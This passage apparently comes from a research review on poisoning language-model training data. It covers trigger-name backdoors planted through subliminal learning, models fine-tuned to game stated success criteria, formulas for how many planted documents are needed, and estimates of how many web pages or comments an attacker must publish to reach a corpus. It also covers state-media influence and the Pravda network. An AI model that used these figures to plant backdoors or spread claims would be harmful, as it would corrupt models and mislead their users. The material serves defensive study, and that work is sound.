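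Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with the trigger name. They checked that the lists contained no words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from a model without the German instruction, it answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question contained the name, and never when it didn't.

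Longer training doesn't explain this. The team trained the model on the 5,000 planted lists alone for as many steps as in the largest mixture, and it still didn't answer in German. With twenty times as many planted lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

The effect also appeared without subliminal learning, as the table shows. The 19th-century persona result comes from an adaptation of the bird-name experiment, and the digit result comes from a small image classifier that learned to misread digits that had a white patch in one corner.

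| Planted behavior | Examples without clean data | Rate | Examples with clean data | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 planted | 0% | 5,000 planted, 100,000 clean | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 planted | 8.1% | 600 planted, 20,000 clean | 71.9% |
| Misreading digits | 500 planted | 9.8% | 500 planted, 9,000 clean | 60.5% |
| Misaligned answers | 970 planted | 6.7% | 194 planted, 776 clean | 15.7% |

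The last row is the most relevant to safety. Its planted examples were small tasks in which the assistant followed an explicit instruction to game the stated criterion for success. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, so that the model associates the bad behavior with the instruction and doesn't show it otherwise. The training data contained no broadly malicious answers. With the instruction present, a model without this fine-tuning gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of questions, and a model trained only on planted examples did so for 6.7%. When clean examples replaced four fifths of the planted ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

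Here the team kept the total at 970 examples, so the model learned more from 194 planted examples than from 970. But the evidence is weaker than for the other behaviors, because the team did three runs per setting and reported each run at the point in training where its rate was highest, which tends to exaggerate the rates. They did this for every mixture, so it is unlikely to account for the whole difference between 6.7% and 15.7%.

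Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two features, one for the task and one for the trigger. Planted examples always contain both, so the model can't tell which of them the planted behavior goes with. Let *u* be the weight it gives to the task and *v* the weight it gives to the trigger. The planted examples push the sum *u* + *v* toward 1, and the clean ones push *u* toward 0. There is also a penalty for moving either weight away from zero, because fine-tuning tends to keep a model close to where it started. One can derive the paper's formula by choosing *u* and *v* to minimize

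*n*ₚ(1 − *u* − *v*)² + (*a* + *q n*꜀)*u*² + *c v*²

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of planted and clean examples, *a* and *c* are the penalties for the task and the trigger, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the planted ones. The solution for the trigger is

*v* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

The team assumes that *a* is much smaller than *c*, since the task takes up most of each example and the trigger is only a name. Without clean data, the model can therefore link the behavior to the task much more easily than to the trigger. The backdoor then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, because the user isn't asking for lists of numbers. Clean examples rule out the task as the explanation, leaving only the trigger.

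With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 planted examples, *v* is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples, and 0.76 with 100,000. In this regression, adding clean data moves *v* closer to a ceiling of 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ). The count of planted examples sets that ceiling, which is 0.77 for 5,000 planted examples and 0.06 for 100.

Several results support this. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 planted ones before it learned to answer in German. When the team removed the name from every example, the effect disappeared. It also weakened when the clean data resembled the planted data less. The rate of misaligned answers in the other experiment was 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions and 6.0% when it was mathematics problems.

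But the formula, which Clarke and colleagues call a simplified hypothesis, doesn't explain every result. Another model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learned to answer in German from 50,000 planted lists without any clean data, which the formula rules out. The effect also depended on the training algorithm, which the formula does not include.

The effect probably would not help someone who plants web pages. The team found that more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the planted share was so low that the average batch contained less than one planted example. In pretraining, a few hundred planted documents would be far below that level. The team did not test pretraining, and their language experiments used only two small models. Their results do show that one can't judge a set of examples safe by training a model on only those examples.

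### A simple model of learning and forgetting

A short calculation shows when the count should matter and when the share should. It is an illustration and not a fit to any experiment. Suppose that *n* planted documents are spread evenly over *N* training steps, that each adds an amount *b* to the strength of a behavior, and that a fraction *k* of whatever the model has learned fades with each step. A document that the model meets at step *t* still contributes *b* exp(−*k*(*N* − *t*)) at the end. Adding up these contributions over the whole run gives a final strength of

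*L* = (*bn*/*kN*)(1 − exp(−*kN*))

The product *kN* measures how much forgetting happens over the whole run. When *kN* is small, the term in brackets is close to *kN*, so the length of training cancels out and *L* is about *bn*, which depends on the count. When *kN* is large, the term in brackets is close to 1, and *L* is about *bn*/(*kN*). Only planted documents seen near the end of training still have an effect, and *L* depends on *n*/*N*, the number of planted documents per step. If batches stay the same size, this number is proportional to the share.

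The table uses *b* = 0.04. The right-hand column gives the number of documents needed to match the strength that 250 documents produce in the first row.

| *kN* | Strength *L* with 250 documents | Documents needed for the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | about 300 |
| 2 | 4.3 | about 550 |
| 20 | 0.5 | about 4,800 |
| 40 | 0.25 | about 9,500 |

From the first row to the third, the amount of training text increases 20-fold and the strength falls by more than half. If the strength stays constant over that range, *kN* must be well below 2 even in the largest corpus, so the model forgets little. The 250-document study did not rule out a 2.5-fold difference in the number of documents required, so *kN* could be as high as about 2.4 in its largest corpus. If the true difference was no more than a quarter, *kN* was at most about 0.5.

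These limits assume that *b* and *k* are the same for every model. If *b* is larger in larger models, as Bowen and colleagues' results would suggest for many behaviors, the difference can hide forgetting. A larger model that gains 2.2 times as much from each document would end up with the same strength at *kN* = 2 as a smaller model at *kN* = 0.1. Souly and colleagues avoid this problem in the runs where they trained the same model on different amounts of text, but those runs cover only a fourfold range.

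The uncertainty matters much more outside the tested range. The training corpus of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* is about 80 times as large as the largest one in the 250-document study. If *kN* was 0.5 in the study's largest corpus, it would be 40 in *JoyAI-LLM Flash*'s, and the number of documents needed would grow about thirtyfold. If *kN* was 0.005 in the smaller corpus, it would be only 0.4 in the larger one, and the number would grow by about a fifth. Both starting values are consistent with the nearly constant count in the experiment, so we can't tell from the experiment alone which prediction is better.

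Forgetting may also be slower than exponential, as the logarithmic decline in one of Souly and colleagues' runs suggests. Suppose a document's remaining effect shrinks in proportion to *τ*^(−*a*), where *τ* is the number of steps since the model was trained on it and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. The number of documents needed then grows as *N*^*a* in long runs. With *a* = 0.1, a writer would hardly notice the increase, since twenty times as much text requires only about 1.35 times as many documents, and 80 times as much about 1.55 times.

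Both versions treat every document as equally effective, which the results of Paulo and colleagues contradict. They also imply that the last documents always count most, but in some fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, examples at the end failed because the learning rate had fallen too low. A better model would let *b* vary with the learning rate and the document.

### Contested claims

In the simple model, clean text neither supports nor contradicts the planted behavior, and training on it only makes the language model forget that behavior. This fits a backdoor with a rare trigger. For a contested claim, the language model's answer may instead depend on how many documents support each side.

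Suppose that a model accepts a claim only when supporting documents make up at least a share *s* of all documents on the question. If *m* documents oppose the claim and *n* support it, then *n*/(*n* + *m*) = *s*, and so

*n* = *sm*/(1 − *s*)

The number of documents required grows in direct proportion to the number of opposing documents. If the required share, *s*, is 20%, a writer needs 250 documents against 1,000 opposing ones and 25,000 against 100,000. The 20% is arbitrary. The actual share would differ between claims, depending on the probability the model already assigns to the claim and how much it learns from each document.

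This share differs from the one in the pretraining experiments because it excludes documents on other subjects. If only a dozen pages discuss a question, the number of documents required stays small even in a corpus of trillions of tokens. For a popular question, a larger crawl will usually bring in more opposing pages, so the number required rises with the corpus even if the model forgets nothing. If nobody opposes the claim, *m* is zero and the formula sets no minimum, but the writer still needs enough documents for the model to learn the claim.

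Fine-tuning experiments with mixed data give some support to this distinction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect advice in sets of 6,000 examples, and misalignment appeared somewhere between 25% and 75% incorrect data. That means at least 1,500 bad examples, mixed with as many as 4,500 good ones. Paulo and colleagues needed only 295 bad examples when there were no good ones. The two studies used different models and tests, and the first can't separate count from share because its total was fixed. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if correct answers to similar questions counteract incorrect ones.

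Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that subliminal learning almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait. This looks like the reverse of what Clarke and colleagues found, and the trigger probably explains the difference. Clean examples help the model learn when the behavior applies if only the planted examples contain a trigger, but if nothing distinguishes the two kinds of example, the clean ones teach the opposite behavior in the same situation. Web pages that oppose a claim someone is trying to spread are closer to the second case.

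Timing can affect how much influence a small number of examples has. Wan and colleagues used 100 fine-tuning examples to teach a model to treat an insulting phrase as positive, despite everything it had learned about those words in pretraining. The examples came after all the opposing text, an advantage that a web page usually lacks.

Studies of how often a fact must appear before a model learns it offer a partial check. The correlation between frequency and recall in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* can't show whether count or share matters, because within a single corpus every fact's share is its count divided by the same total. The correlation also fits a straight line in *n* poorly. The study's logarithmic pattern implies that recall improves as much from 10,000 mentions to 20,000 as from 10 to 20, whereas under the formula for *L* the

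larger increase would add a thousand times as much strength. But recall can't exceed 100%, so it need not rise in proportion to the strength of what the model has learned.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* is more informative because it measured forgetting. The simple model reproduces the paper's threshold interval between encounters when *kN* is large. If a behavior appears only once *L* reaches *θ*, then *bn*/(*kN*) must be at least *θ*, so the gap between documents, *N*/*n*, can be at most *b*/(*kθ*) steps. Because this maximum gap is fixed, a corpus twice as long needs twice as many documents. The evidence therefore suggests that in long runs, learning a fact depends on the documents' share of the corpus, even when no other page contradicts the fact.

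The gibberish backdoor didn't behave this way, at least up to gaps of about a billion tokens. One possible reason is that its trigger was so unusual that later text rarely changed what the model had learned about it. A fact about a person consists of ordinary names and words that appear in many other contexts, so later text may be more likely to make the model forget it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

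### Average damage and the share

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (September 2026) gives a share-based rule for general damage, Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on ordinary text and *ε* is the planted share. The researchers didn't measure whether any trigger worked, and they used larger planted shares than backdoor studies do because they wanted to see overall quality decline. The exponent *a* is generally not a whole number, and most of the paper is about why.

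By a standard argument, *a* should equal 2. Training on clean data brings a model's parameters close to a minimum of the loss, and a small share of bad data moves them away from it by a distance proportional to *ε*. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage should grow as *ε*². Ten times as much planted text would then do a hundred times as much damage. The paper proves that 2 is normally the only possible exponent under these smooth conditions, so a fractional exponent means that some assumption in the argument must fail.

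The researchers attribute this to rare but important examples. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training loses some useful information, but allowing them more influence also gives planted data more influence. The best balance shifts as *ε* changes, which can produce a fractional exponent. The researchers worked this out exactly for a form of linear regression in which the probability that a clean example is larger than *x* falls as *x*^(−*r*).

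The exponent then depends on the amount of data per dimension of the problem. It is *r*/(*r* + 2) if data and dimensions grow together, and 2 − 2/*r* if data is plentiful. For *r* = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the planted share to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 21 in the second. The researchers hypothesize that this regression result extends to real language models, and they have some numerical evidence for it.

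They also found that both *C* and *a* increased with model size at a comparable point in training. A larger *C* means more damage, but a larger *a* means the damage shrinks faster as the planted share falls. Larger models could therefore be damaged more by heavily contaminated data but less by the tiny shares that a few hundred documents make up.

All of this is consistent with a count rule for backdoors, because a backdoor barely changes the average loss on ordinary text. If a trigger occurs in one of every million passages and the planted behavior raises the loss on those passages by 5, the average loss and Δ each rise by only 0.000005, even if the backdoor works every time.

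## Measurements of which published documents enter training data

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers put the planted text into the training data themselves. When someone publishes text on the web instead, a crawler has to collect it and the developer's filters have to keep it, and the publisher usually can't find out whether either happened. The publisher might therefore have to publish many more pages than the number of planted pages the model trains on, or fewer if the developer repeats them.

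### Altering Wikipedia

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic estimate of how much training data an outsider could alter. Most earlier research assumed that an attacker could change the data and studied the consequences.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. If a listed site's domain registration lapses, whoever buys the domain next controls what later users download from it. Researchers examined ten image datasets of this kind and found that $1,000 would have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. They checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

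Wikipedia matters more for language models. Developers train on copies that Wikipedia releases periodically. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that copy permanently. The team studied 18 months of past edits to see how long bad ones usually lasted, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

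The team did not test this by making edits. They assumed only one attempt per article, which makes the estimate low, but they also left out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. They expect these would probably stop anyone from reaching 6.5%.

Zhang and colleagues later converted the estimate into a share of a whole training corpus. They took Wikipedia to be 4.3% of the data for an earlier Olmo model and concluded that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of the corpus, more than twice the 0.1% used in their own experiments.

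This conversion appears to be wrong. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes the corpus of the same name, lists 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion. That share is 0.14%, which would lower the result to about 0.009%, or a thirtieth of the published figure. Zhang and colleagues also describe the 6.5% as a share of Wikipedia's tokens, but it is a share of Wikipedia's articles, and a malicious edit need not replace a whole article.

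If the number of planted documents matters more than their share, though, the correction makes less difference than it seems to. Dolma has 6.2 million encyclopedia documents, and 6.5% of them is about 400,000, or 1,600 times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment. Wikipedia is protected by its editors, who would notice an attack on anything like that scale, rather than by its small share of the corpus.

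Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Olmo 3 used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so later edits couldn't reach the model through that source.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten image datasets what they had found. Six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that show whether an image has changed. The team also gave the most popular downloading program an option to check these hashes. However, images with harmless changes, such as resizing, also fail the check. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their hashes.

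For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in a random order, or holding each copy back so that trusted editors could correct it before release. They estimated that editors catch about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the copying process. Neither kind of fix works for the web as a whole, because Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators to correct it.

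### Following comments through the filters

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) measures whether text on ordinary websites enters training data. The researchers, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, studied comments on other people's pages, which propagandists already post in bulk to influence human readers.

The researchers copied pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and replaced existing comments in the copies with planted ones, which were questions with answers and averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the publicly available tools that prepared Olmo 3's web data. They posted nothing on live websites.

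| Stage | Share that passed | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

About one page in 750 therefore entered the training data with a planted comment on it. Deduplication did not change this figure.

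The filters score whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. Of the planted comments that survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of ordinary comments. The team doesn't consider this difference significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but survival didn't significantly improve.

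Text that human readers can see may not reach a model. The team ran a similar analysis on automated advertising and found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots, because browsers fetch the advertisements only after the page has loaded. Even when the team used a crawler that waited for the advertisements, none of the advertisers' text appeared in the pages.

The researchers conclude that comments are a practical way to get planted text into pretraining data. They calculate that someone would have to try to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 planted comments into the corpus, which they think automated commenting could do. They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool, but that comparison assumes a planted comment on every page that has comments.

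The calculation is probably too favorable to the attacker. The 3.4% is the share of pages on which the team detected comments, and many of the sites hosting those pages wouldn't publish a stranger's comment. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. The researchers acknowledge that some sites may also have defenses against automated posting that don't show up in a saved page.

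A surviving comment is also much shorter than the documents in the 250-document study. At roughly 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in that study. If the effect depends on the total amount of text, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to try to comment on more than six million pages.

The team's own training runs are more relevant to propaganda than the gibberish experiment, because the team planted a preference for one of two named entities. The smallest amount of planted text was 0.001% of tokens, or about 10,000 comments' worth for the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. After pretraining, that model's answers favored the promoted entity 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was only 2.3 percentage points, or one or two of the 60 test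 comparisons.

The researchers also tried planted text without labels marking the question and the answer, which would be harder to filter out. Before fine-tuning, the highest dose, 0.1%, worked about as well as labeled text, but after fine-tuning almost none of the effect remained in the two largest models. So the study gives good evidence that comments can reach a corpus, but weak evidence that they would change what a finished chatbot prefers.

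### How developers' choices change the number

The same page may count many times in one corpus and not at all in another, partly because corpora are deduplicated differently. Ettinger and colleagues compared documents across all 104 of their snapshots, so a page that stayed online unchanged for years counted once in their pool. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, was deduplicated only within each of 96 snapshots, so the same page could appear up to 96 times.

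Soldaini and colleagues built Dolma's web data from only 25 of the 97 Common Crawl snapshots then available, because those gave them as much text as they wanted. A page that appeared only in the other 72 could not get into that data.

Quality filters can have an even larger effect. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes two versions of FineWeb that keep only pages with a high enough score for educational value. The stricter version has 1.3 trillion tokens and the looser one 5.4 trillion, so changing one threshold changes the amount of text by a factor of four. Soldaini and colleagues chose simpler rules instead of a trained quality classifier to filter Dolma's web pages. They also dislike the term "quality filter" because they consider the criteria behind such filters inherently ideological.

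Developers then decide how much to use from each source. For Olmo 3, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and picked the proportions they predicted would give the best test results. The final mix has about 55% as many tokens from the general web crawl as the pool, but 4.5 times as many from a collection of mathematical web pages. On average, a token from that collection therefore appears in the mix about eight times as often as one from the general crawl.

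This weighting works partly by repetition. At Olmo 3's maximum of seven passes, 36 pages would be enough for a model to train on planted text 250 times. But seven passes over one page probably affect the model less than one pass over seven different pages. The Olmo team cites earlier research that found the benefit of repetition falls quickly after a handful of passes.

Machine-written training data can reduce or increase how much published documents contribute to training. In the 100-billion-token phase that follows Olmo 3's pretraining, datasets written by language models or labeled synthetic make up about 58% of the tokens, and web pages make up 27%. This leaves less room for what people publish. But models produce much of this text by rewriting published work. The Olmo team had one model turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and another write questions about Wikipedia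 passages. The Wikipedia questions and their passages contributed 3.0 billion tokens to this phase, more than the 2.5 billion that Wikipedia and Wikibooks contributed to pretraining. One published text can therefore lead to several training documents, none in the writer's own words.

Rewriting removes some kinds of planted text far more often than others. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased pages that contained planted text. A claim that one entity was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters following a trigger survived in only 1.2%, and the trigger for a harmful-request backdoor survived in 6.7%. If a developer rewrote its whole corpus this way, an attacker would need about 80 times as many pages to plant a gibberish backdoor, but only about 1.5 times as many to spread an ordinary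 claim. The gibberish backdoor is easier to teach than the claim once the documents are in the corpus, so rewriting removes some of that advantage.

### From published pages to pages in the corpus

If a fraction *p* of published pages enters the corpus, the number a writer must publish to get *n* of them in is, on average,

*N* = *n*/*p*

If the model trains on each surviving page *r* times and every pass counts equally, this becomes *n*/(*pr*).

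Olmo 3 provides a value for *p*. Its final mix has about one web document for every eighty crawled, so *p* is about 1.25%. Getting 250 pages into the corpus would then take about 20,000 published pages. (The count for the final mix probably includes repeats, since the paper lists more code documents in the mix than in the pool they came from. In that case, 20,000 is the number needed for 250 passes, and fewer than 250 different pages would get in.)

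But the crawl includes many copies of the same pages, and a writer publishes a page only once. Deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that passed the filters. If the rejected documents were duplicated about as often, *p* for a distinct page is closer to 5%.

Language filtering accounts for much of the remaining loss. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of Common Crawl's documents count as English, and Olmo 3's data pipeline discards the rest. For a distinct English page, *p* would be about 12%.

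A German corpus gives a similar figure. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small model trained mainly on German, reports how many documents from one Common Crawl snapshot remained after each filter. Of 2.3 billion documents, 19.2 million passed the language filter, and 1.87 million remained after the other filters and deduplication. That is 0.08% of the snapshot and 9.7% of the documents that passed the language filter. A later quality filter removed about half of the remaining words.

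| Source | What counts as one try | *p* | Tries needed for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | Any crawled copy of a page | 1.25% | 20,000 |
| Same | A distinct page (estimate) | 5% | 5,000 |
| Same | A distinct English page (estimate) | 12% | 2,000 |
| *From Data to Device* | A page that passed the German filter | 9.7% | 2,600 |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Any crawled page, with or without comments | 0.13% | 190,000 |
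| Same | A comment already on a page | 4% | 6,300 |
| Same | A comment already on an English page (estimate) | 10% | 2,600 |

The figures in the last column differ almost a hundredfold, mostly because the sources count different things. For text already on a crawled page in the right language, *p* is around one in ten in all three sources. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comment study used Olmo 3's filters. Still, a writer in the corpus's main language might need to publish about 2,500 pages, rather than 190,000, to get 250 of them into the corpus.

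Other behaviors would require more published pages. At the same rate, it would take about 25,000 pages to supply the 2,500 documents that produced a barely measurable backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and 20,000 to 100,000 to supply the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that taught models a false claim in fine-tuning. A contested claim might well need more in pretraining.

These figures are averages over very different websites, but one person's pages tend to share a domain, a style and a subject, so a filter that rejects one may reject most of them. A writer might therefore get nearly all of their pages into a corpus, or none. The figures also start from pages that Common Crawl had already copied. None of these studies measures how likely Common Crawl is to copy a new page, so the true numbers are higher by an unknown amount.

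It is also unclear how far these measurements apply to commercial chatbots. In 2024, Soldaini and colleagues wrote that the developers of GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, including its size. Even companies that let anyone download their models, such as Meta with Llama 2, often described the data only vaguely. The researchers who studied comments caution that the major AI companies' crawlers may cover different sites, visit them at different intervals and filter them differently. Without the companies' records, outsiders can't calculate *p* for the chatbots that most people use.

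## Observations of deployed chatbots

Outsiders can't inspect the training data behind commercial chatbots, but they can question the chatbots and compare the answers with published material. When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, its model may have learned the claim in training, or the system may have retrieved a page containing it while answering, and the user sees the same sentence either way. Most of the famous cases look like retrieval. The best evidence of learning comes from a study of state media, whose publishers probably weren't trying to influence AI models.

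### State media in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked whether governments that control the press at home also influence models built by foreign companies. Five of their six studies concern China. For these they had two collections of text that the state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

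The team looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus that its makers had derived from Common Crawl and deduplicated. They counted how often each sequence of five words occurred in a document and compared documents by cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* and *b* are the two documents' lists of counts. Identical documents score 1, and documents with no five-word sequence in common score 0. The team counted anything from 0.2 upward as a match. For two documents of equal length that never repeat a sequence, this means sharing a fifth of their sequences.

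About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents CulturaX has from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text. The matching documents outnumbered the articles in the two collections by more than four to one, which suggests that a lot of copied text survives deduplication when the pages around it differ.

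OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the team tested their models for signs of memorization. The team chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state texts, and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorized if the number of edits needed to turn the continuation into the real ending, divided by the length, was below 0.4. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the phrases from other web pages.

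The team estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, and they got similar results with longer phrases and with randomly selected paragraphs. These results suggest that the models weren't just guessing, even though official prose is formulaic. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. Consumer chat interfaces don't usually offer that setting, so the team was presumably querying the models directly, without web search. If so, the models had learned these phrases in training.

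### What the state text did to answers

Memorizing a phrase doesn't necessarily change a model's opinions, so Waight and colleagues ran a training experiment. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text. They trained each copy on up to 64,000 documents of one kind, either scripted news, other news from the state-controlled press on similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions. Finally, they used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had only the instruction fine-tuning.

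After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

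The smallest dose was 6,400 documents, so the effect may start with fewer. That dose falls within the range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents in which Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs typically emerged, and the conditions were similarly favorable. Each training step used a batch of 64 documents, all of the chosen kind, so the model was trained on all 6,400 in 100 consecutive steps. These steps came after the rest of its pretraining, which had included little other Chinese text to contradict the documents. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that text seen late in training probably has more influence, and they present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. The effect did survive supervised fine-tuning, a realistic step that many such experiments lack, though the fine-tuning was light and in another language.

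The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by languages that share many characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. This difference between languages let the team examine commercial models they couldn't retrain. If Chinese state text influences a model, the model should describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in both languages, with the answers translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing. When language models did the judging, the figures for questions about China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern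 also held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

To compare countries, the team chose 37 that are home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text. They asked about 134 questions per country. The less press freedom a country had, the more a model tended to favor its government in the national language compared with English. The result was similar when the team replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. The pattern didn't appear for questions about the United States or China, so the models weren't simply more positive about every government in these languages.

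These audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, reran several of them in 2026 on current models and posted the results on his website. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how much a model favored the government was −0.89. Every current model he tested still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed the held-out phrases much more often than the older ones had.

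It is less clear how much of the difference between languages comes from state media. Chinese web pages in general may be more favorable to the Chinese government, partly because censors remove criticism, and ordinary Chinese pages also had some effect in the Llama experiment. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many ways that could affect what people write online. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that influence through training data best explains all six together. I think that is reasonable for China, where they have evidence from the corpus, the memorized phrases and the experiment, but for the other countries they have only the correlation.

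Developers' decisions can also produce the same kind of answer. The team found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favorable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. Its developer, which operates under Chinese regulation, may have trained it to answer that way, so an audit of its answers can't isolate the effect of web text.

CulturaX contains about 12,000 times as many matches as the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiment, so none of this is evidence that a few documents are enough. The team expects such influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country. A smaller study of vaccine schedules suggested that public health agencies can influence models in the same way.

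### The Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network appears to be a more deliberate attempt to influence AI models. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have very few readers, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network's likely purpose was to manipulate AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

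It also argued that a larger set of pro-Russian narratives is more likely to end up in a model. This is plausible, but the number of articles published is a poor guide to the number a model trains on, because much of the network's output repeats the same stories and deduplication would remove many copies. The material can also reach training data through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts.

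A month after the warning, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported the best-known test, an audit of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to the full text in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard took 15 false claims the network had spread and asked about each in three ways. One wording was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

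Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned obscure details in the network's own stories. The researchers entered each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

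| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to the network | 12.4% | 8% |

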